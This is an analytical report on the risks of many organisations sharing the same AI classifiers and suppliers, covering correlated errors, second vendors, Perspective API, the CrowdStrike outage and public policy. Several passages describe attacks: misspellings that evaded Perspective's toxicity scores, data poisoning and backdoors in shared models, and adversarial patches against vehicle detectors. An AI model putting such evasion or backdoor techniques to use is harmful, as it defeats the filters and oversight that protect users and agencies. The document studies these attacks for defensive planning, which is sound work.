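The digit classifiers provide cleaner evidence. The team trained the most varied group of 20 classifiers on 240,000 images that a single teacher had labelled. Afterwards, it took fewer attacks to break 85 percent of the group, but each classifier on its own was about as hard to break as before, so testing them separately would not have revealed the change.

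Buyers can seldom find out which other models' outputs a model was trained on. If a company replaces a Llama-based product with a Qwen-based one for variety, both may have been trained on outputs from DeepSeek's models.

### The case for sharing

Sharing has large benefits, including better accuracy. If the ten organisations in the earlier example share a filter that is better than any they could afford separately, and it fails 2 percent of the time instead of 5, the expected number of failures drops from 0.5 to 0.2. But the chance that all ten fail together rises from practically zero with independent filters to 2 percent. If each failure does the same damage, sharing is still the better choice unless a simultaneous failure does extra damage equal to more than 15 single failures (0.3 failures avoided, divided by the 0.02 chance of a simultaneous failure). The extra damage surely wouldn't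 be that large if the filters let through unwanted advertising, but it might be if hospitals all lost their computers on the same day.

A shared tool can also pool what its users know. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 applicants, each firm with its own imperfect estimate of how good the applicants were. The firms hired better people with separate estimates than with one shared estimate of the same quality. They did best when a single shared algorithm averaged everybody's estimates, because every decision then used all the available information instead of one firm's small share.

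Correlated errors reduce this benefit as well. If n estimates each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the simulation, the error in each estimate had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5. Averaging ten estimates with independent errors would reduce this to 0.16, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only to 0.37, and even a thousand estimates would barely reduce it further. Hedden and Raghavan consider independent errors implausible, since hiring algorithms often learn from overlapping data and managers share prejudices such as a preference for attractive applicants. They use this to argue against variety, which may be worth less in practice than its supporters think. The same argument applies equally to the averaged algorithm, which also requires paying for all the separate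 estimates first.

Faults in a shared tool are easier to find, and one supplier can repair them for everyone, as Cylance did. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to trace in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants between employers only because one company held all the records. But central records don't guarantee that anyone analyzes them properly. Pymetrics had earlier pooled all positions and found no racial difference large enough to attract legal scrutiny. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that for Black applicants, about 11 percent of positions fell short of the official American standard.

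Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single target may encourage people to game it, but argue that an averaged score would reduce the effect, because someone who raises one of ten component scores by 20 points raises the average by only 2. This works if the attacker can influence just one component. An attacker who can test the finished tool will look for changes to any of the ten components that move the average.

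The objection to monoculture that they find most convincing is that people who share all their information tend to settle on the same choice early and stop trying others, which can happen without any attacker. In a simulation, 1,000 people in turn picked whichever of two options had worked better so far. They were more likely to end up wrong about which option was better when they all saw the same record than when separate groups kept separate records. A shared filter could get stuck in a similar way if it discards every message of a certain kind, because nobody would find out that some of them were harmless.

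### When a second vendor adds real independence

An organisation that worries about depending on one product can buy another and block whatever either of them flags. How much this helps depends on one number:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

If two products each miss 5 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.25 percent of attacks get past both. If the second product instead misses 60 percent of what the first missed, which is about how often both rivals repeated the best service's mistakes on spoken digits, 3 percent get past both. The second licence costs the same in either case. False alarms also add up, so two filters that each block 1 percent of legitimate mail may together block almost 2 percent.

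Different company names are weak evidence that products are independent, since some antivirus products from different companies share an engine. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same problem with language models acting as traders in financial markets. When the models were given deliberately misleading information, their markets were distorted five to seven times as much as markets with random noise alone, because the models failed together. Using more models from more providers did not remove the main cause, which was that the models started with similar assumptions.

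Two products are more likely to fail independently if they differ in network design, the source of their training labels, and the model used to train them. They are even more likely to do so if they examine different kinds of evidence. For example, text added to a malicious program can't fool a monitor that watches what the program does, and a satellite image is a better check on a ship-tracking website than another ship-tracking website.

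The protection the two products offer also depends on how a group of organisations uses them. If every organisation runs both, an attacker has to find one input that passes both. If half the organisations run one product and half run the other, a single attack can still succeed against half of them, and the attacker needs a second attack for the rest. That second attack may not be hard to find, since attacks tailored to single antivirus products worked well for Yang and colleagues.

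A buyer can estimate how much a second product would add before paying for it, by collecting a few hundred attacks that the first product missed and running the second on them. The second product is a useful addition if it catches nine in ten. If it catches only four in ten, its advertised detection rate of 95 percent is a poor guide to what it would add. The buyer should then repeat the test with attacks designed to beat both products, because a competent attacker will find out that the second one is there.

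## Governments and companies that depend on one supplier

A buyer can prepare for false outputs by checking what a second product would catch, but depending on one supplier carries two other risks. A faulty update can disable every customer's tool at once, and the service can stop because the supplier closes it or a government intervenes. Protecting against one of these risks may not protect against the others. For example, a company that has thoroughly tested a classifier for backdoors can still lose it at a few months' notice.

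### False scores from Perspective

Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A website sends the text to Google's servers and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Four years after launch, Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day. According to VentureBeat, users included the *New York Times*, Vox Media, OpenWeb and Disqus. The last two run comment sections for other websites, so many small sites may have relied on Perspective without dealing with Jigsaw.

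*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes tests from February 2017, soon after Perspective launched. The researchers took nine abusive phrases from the tool's website and misspelled the insults by doubling or swapping letters or by adding dots or spaces. They also negated each phrase.

| Phrase | Original score | Misspelled | Negated |
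|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| Average of all nine | 85% | 14% | 76% |

Misspelling an insult is a simple form of evasion because people can still read it. The last column shows the opposite error, where "It's not stupid and wrong" scored almost as high as the insult. This suggests that the classifier was responding mostly to individual words. A misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an abuser could compile a list and reuse it on any site that relied on Perspective.

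Nine phrases are too few to show how often such tricks worked, and Jigsaw later replaced the model. Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that the website invited users to correct its scores. They warned that false corrections could poison later versions, as spammers have tried to do with Gmail, but they did not test this.

The harm from a false score depends on how the site uses it. The *New York Times* used the scores to help moderators sort comments, so a person could still remove a disguised insult. A site that published any comment scoring below a threshold would publish the insult without anyone reviewing it first.

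Researchers relied on Perspective as well. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29 of those papers, and to evaluate such models in 61. Using one classifier for both jobs can hide its mistakes. An early version of Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who filtered training data with it would have removed some of those sentences, and the model would then have scored better for avoiding them on a test that used the same ratings.

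### Updates that reach every customer

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving customers version numbers or a list of changes. Researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text for testing language models. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

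The later version may well have been more accurate. But a publisher who compared one year's comments with the previous year's could have reported a fall in abuse that was entirely due to the update.

The update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 accidentally did far more damage. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it new instructions about what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one such set of instructions to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

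CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to new instructions that made the software look for a 21st value when it had received only 20. The software therefore read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

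A supplier can limit this kind of damage by releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike's mistake was so expensive because the update spread quickly. If the company had first sent the instructions to one in a hundred of those computers, about 80,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped there. Staging works well for crashes because they appear immediately, but it would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used yet. It also makes most customers wait for protection against new attacks, and Cylance's customers benefited from the company's ability to repair a weak classifier quickly.

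### When the service stops

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw would consider requests for access or higher limits only until February. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It explains that AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a separate toxicity classifier.

A publisher can't simply connect a replacement and keep the old threshold. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score s were an accurate probability for that collection, it would mean something else on a site where the toxic share is r:

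odds that the comment is toxic = s/(1 − s) × r/(1 − r)

If 5 percent of a site's comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.8 has odds of 4 × 0.053, or 0.21, of being toxic, a probability of about 17 percent. Publishers had to find a workable threshold by trial and error, and they will have to do it again with any tool whose scores mean something different.

Researchers have a harder problem because nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement. Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve some of the record. Someone could use those scores to train an imitation of Perspective, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's spam scores, but it would only approximate the original.

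Perspective's users had at least ten months to prepare, but a government can act much faster. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) discusses how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Nobody has suggested that poisoning was involved. Even a customer who had chosen the supplier carefully, tested the model and paid every bill would have needed another model that day. Foreign governments have the least control over this danger because another state makes the decision.

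The American military's use of Claude shows a longer chain of dependence, because Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, a targeting system from the data company Palantir. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used the system to strike 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. One strike that day killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike, and that a human makes the final decision. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Nobody has alleged poisoning in this case either.

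Anthropic supplied Claude but could not see how the military used it. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* reports that the military was using Claude despite an order from President Trump banning it, and that Claude had reached classified work through Palantir and Amazon. Removing a model from a working system takes time, especially when another company built that system. The continued use is only moderate evidence of dependence, since the military may have been able to manage without Claude and chosen not to.

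### One poisoned source and many agencies

Governments also depend on suppliers they have no contract with. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that a single compromise can reach many agencies through the free models and data they build on.

Hershkovitz argues that agencies seldom build an AI system from scratch. They download a public model and fine-tune it, sometimes inside a classified network, and rarely check the earlier stages of its training. Anything planted in the model comes with it, so an attacker could influence a classified system without breaking into it. If several agencies start from the same language model, one flaw could affect visa applications, fraud checks and emergency alerts at once, and no agency would see the whole pattern. Hershkovitz adds that a backdoor could stay hidden for years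 if its trigger appeared only in a war or another crisis.

He also expects suspicion alone to cause harm, because leaders who distrust a system will overrule it or stop using it. An adversary might cause some of this harm just by claiming to have poisoned a popular model.

The four cases he presents do not show such a chain. Users corrupted the chatbot Tay directly. The "attacks" he describes on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection were the harmless tests by Carlini and colleagues. The Pravda network's articles have reached chatbots mainly through retrieval. The fourth case is a research experiment on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. His account of how poison could spread is plausible, but his claim that this is already among the most realistic ways into national security systems goes beyond the evidence.

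*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a similar argument with better precedents. It divides the shared resources into datasets, trained models and software libraries (collections of ready-made code). Google's engineers once cut their translation program from 500,000 lines to 500 by relying on such resources. One library they used contained 2.5 million lines, which they could hardly have checked themselves.

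For ordinary software, Lohn can cite real attacks:

- Intruders added a password to firewalls made by Juniper Networks. It looked like a programmer's leftover note, and nobody noticed it for two years.
- A volunteer took over Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, and changed it to steal Bitcoin. The theft began only when the code ran inside one particular wallet program.
- In 2016 a student gave harmless code names that resembled those of popular libraries. People ran it from 23 US government accounts and two military ones.

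These cases show that one upstream change can reach many organisations, including governments. The second also had something like a trigger. But a computer runs planted code exactly as written, whereas planted data must survive filtering and training, and even then it only makes some outputs more likely. Lohn relies on laboratory experiments for poisoned datasets and models, and he acknowledges that nobody can say exactly how serious the risk is.

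The 250-document result has since strengthened Lohn's case. But backdoors can fade with further training, so if agencies fine-tune the same poisoned model in different ways, the backdoor may not work in every agency's version.

### What attackers would need in practice

The most useful test of these fears is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the research organisation RAND that Lohn co-authored. The team examined what it would take to hide a valuable vehicle from a military system that combines cameras, radar and intercepted radio. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers imply.

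Their first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about the classifier. They trained a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time and attacked it by altering pixels. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier reduced its accuracy to 8 percent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18 percent.

The attack was much harder to carry out in the physical world. The team had full knowledge of three vehicle detectors and designed patterns to confuse them. When they added the patterns to digital images, detection fell almost to zero. They then fixed printed versions to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns caused errors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the details. At realistic distances, a pattern might have to be as big as a football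 field.

Zhang and colleagues add that even a pattern that worked 99 percent of the time would fail in one video frame out of 100. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that each frame is an independent attempt. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden much longer.

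On simulated radar images, reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining it on images with reflectors restored the score to 56 percent. For intercepted speech, the team compared a mathematically designed attack with cruder changes to the recordings:

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
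| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is unfair because the inventors of the adversarial noise designed it to fool transcription, not speaker identification. It fooled transcription every time on digital files, but failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, because the extra noise destroyed its effect.

This study covers only evasion that hides objects. It leaves out decoys, poisoning and attackers who are already inside the network, so it does not refute Hershkovitz or Lohn, but it does help to judge which of their scenarios are more plausible. Sharing a public model gives an attacker full knowledge of it, but that knowledge made a difference of only ten percentage points in the first experiment and was not enough to make the attack work in the drone test. Hershkovitz suggests that a pattern painted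 on enemy vehicles could trigger a backdoor. A camera would have to see that pattern from just as far away, so the pattern could fail for the same reason as the patches on the Jeep. A trigger made of words does not have this problem, because anyone can put a phrase in an email or a visa application. His argument is therefore more convincing for systems that read text than for those that watch the ground from the air.

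Attackers may also have easier options. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who can alter images inside a military network can do more destructive things there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones. A government should probably secure its passwords and servers before it buys elaborate defences against poisoning.

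### Choosing among the remedies

No single remedy covers all three dangers.

| Remedy | False outputs | Faulty update | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of data origin | Show who used a bad source | Show who has the bad version | Show which systems will stop |
| Independent testing | Finds known weaknesses | Works if done before installation | No help |
| Second supplier | Helps if its errors differ | Helps if it runs separately | Helps if staff have practised switching |
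| Manual fallback | Helps once someone notices | Helps, at lower volume | Helps, at lower volume |
| Incident reporting | Warns other customers | Warns other customers | Little help |

Lohn recommends that government projects keep an inventory of the data, models and libraries in each system. When someone discovers a poisoned model, an agency with an inventory can quickly find out whether it is affected. He also proposes a list of hashes and a central store of trusted copies. A file that was poisoned before anyone recorded its hash would still pass a hash check. The central store would also be a shared source, so a mistake there would reach every agency that trusted it.

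Independent testing is most useful when buyers use their own material. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. It used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged tweets that really were uncivil) with recall R (the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

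Perspective scored at most 0.33 at any threshold, where a perfect classifier scores 1. Jigsaw had built it to detect toxicity, which is not quite the same thing, but a researcher could have discovered the problem before the project began by testing it on a few hundred labelled tweets. Attack tests are harder to design. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) advises the US Air Force to attack the AI component during testing, but cautions that such tests cannot cover every possible weakness. Some published attacks may not deserve much attention. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce several and suspected that the inventors had published only their best examples.

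The obvious protection against losing a supplier is to have a second one. *AI in Government*, an essay by prue (2025) on the forum LessWrong, cites the precedent of the Pentagon, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required that at least two factories be able to make each critical electronic component.

The comparison is imperfect. A second factory made an interchangeable chip, so the military could switch easily, but the new chip could share any design flaw in the original. A second language model may avoid some of the first model's errors, but it will answer the same instructions differently, so staff must adapt and retest everything built around the first. The two models may also run in the same cloud or on the same make of chip, and a failure there could stop both.

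An agency that uses several systems at once needs a good way to combine their answers. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. They recommend combining the evidence over time instead of counting votes. An agency that builds its own backup may also weaken it by dividing the training data. When Zhang and colleagues split the data among three image classifiers, each was right only 10 to 12 percent of the time under attack, compared with 18 percent for a single classifier trained on all of it.

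Going back to manual work is the only remedy that needs no other supplier, but it limits how much an organization can handle. According to Perspective API's *Case Studies*, moderators at the *New York Times* could once handle comments on only about 10 percent of articles, and Perspective allowed the paper to triple that number. If the paper lost Perspective and had no replacement, it would presumably have to close about two thirds of those comment sections. A newspaper can accept that, but a hospital or a tax office can't turn away two thirds of its work. Manual work also depends on skills that fade, which is why shipping companies are retraining crews to navigate without satellites.

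Reporting incidents is comparatively inexpensive, but the organisation that reports is embarrassed while others get most of the benefit. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop held by CSET and Stanford University, discusses barriers that keep organisations from sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike published a detailed explanation within three weeks of crashing eight million computers, but it could hardly have hidden a failure that large. Customers are much less likely to hear about a classifier that has quietly become less accurate, so they should ask for a contract that gives them advance notice of model changes and keeps the old version available for a period so they can compare the two.

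Most companies could sensibly start with an inventory, a private set of test cases to run after every update, and a written plan for working without the tool. A second supplier is worth its cost mainly where a stoppage of several days would do serious harm. A company that hires one should send it some real work every month, because a contract nobody has used may not help in an emergency.

### European law and financial supervision

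Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data or pretrained components and against adversarial examples. The article also lists backup plans as one way to make a system robust.

The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A buyer can put the same requirements in a contract now.

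The Act's high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants and many uses of face recognition. It generally leaves out spam filters and antivirus products, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, such as Maven. Article 15 also applies to each system separately, so a thousand employers could all rent the same compliant hiring tool and the article would not limit their dependence on it.

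Financial regulators look at that dependence more directly, because a supplier that serves many banks can endanger them all at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) about reliance on a few AI suppliers. The board's follow-up in October 2025 found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the problem.

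The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, which puts them under direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank may use an OpenAI or Anthropic model without a contract with either company, by renting it through a cloud provider or buying a product that contains it. Supervisors can count how many banks depend on one model only if the registers also record which models are in the services that banks buy.
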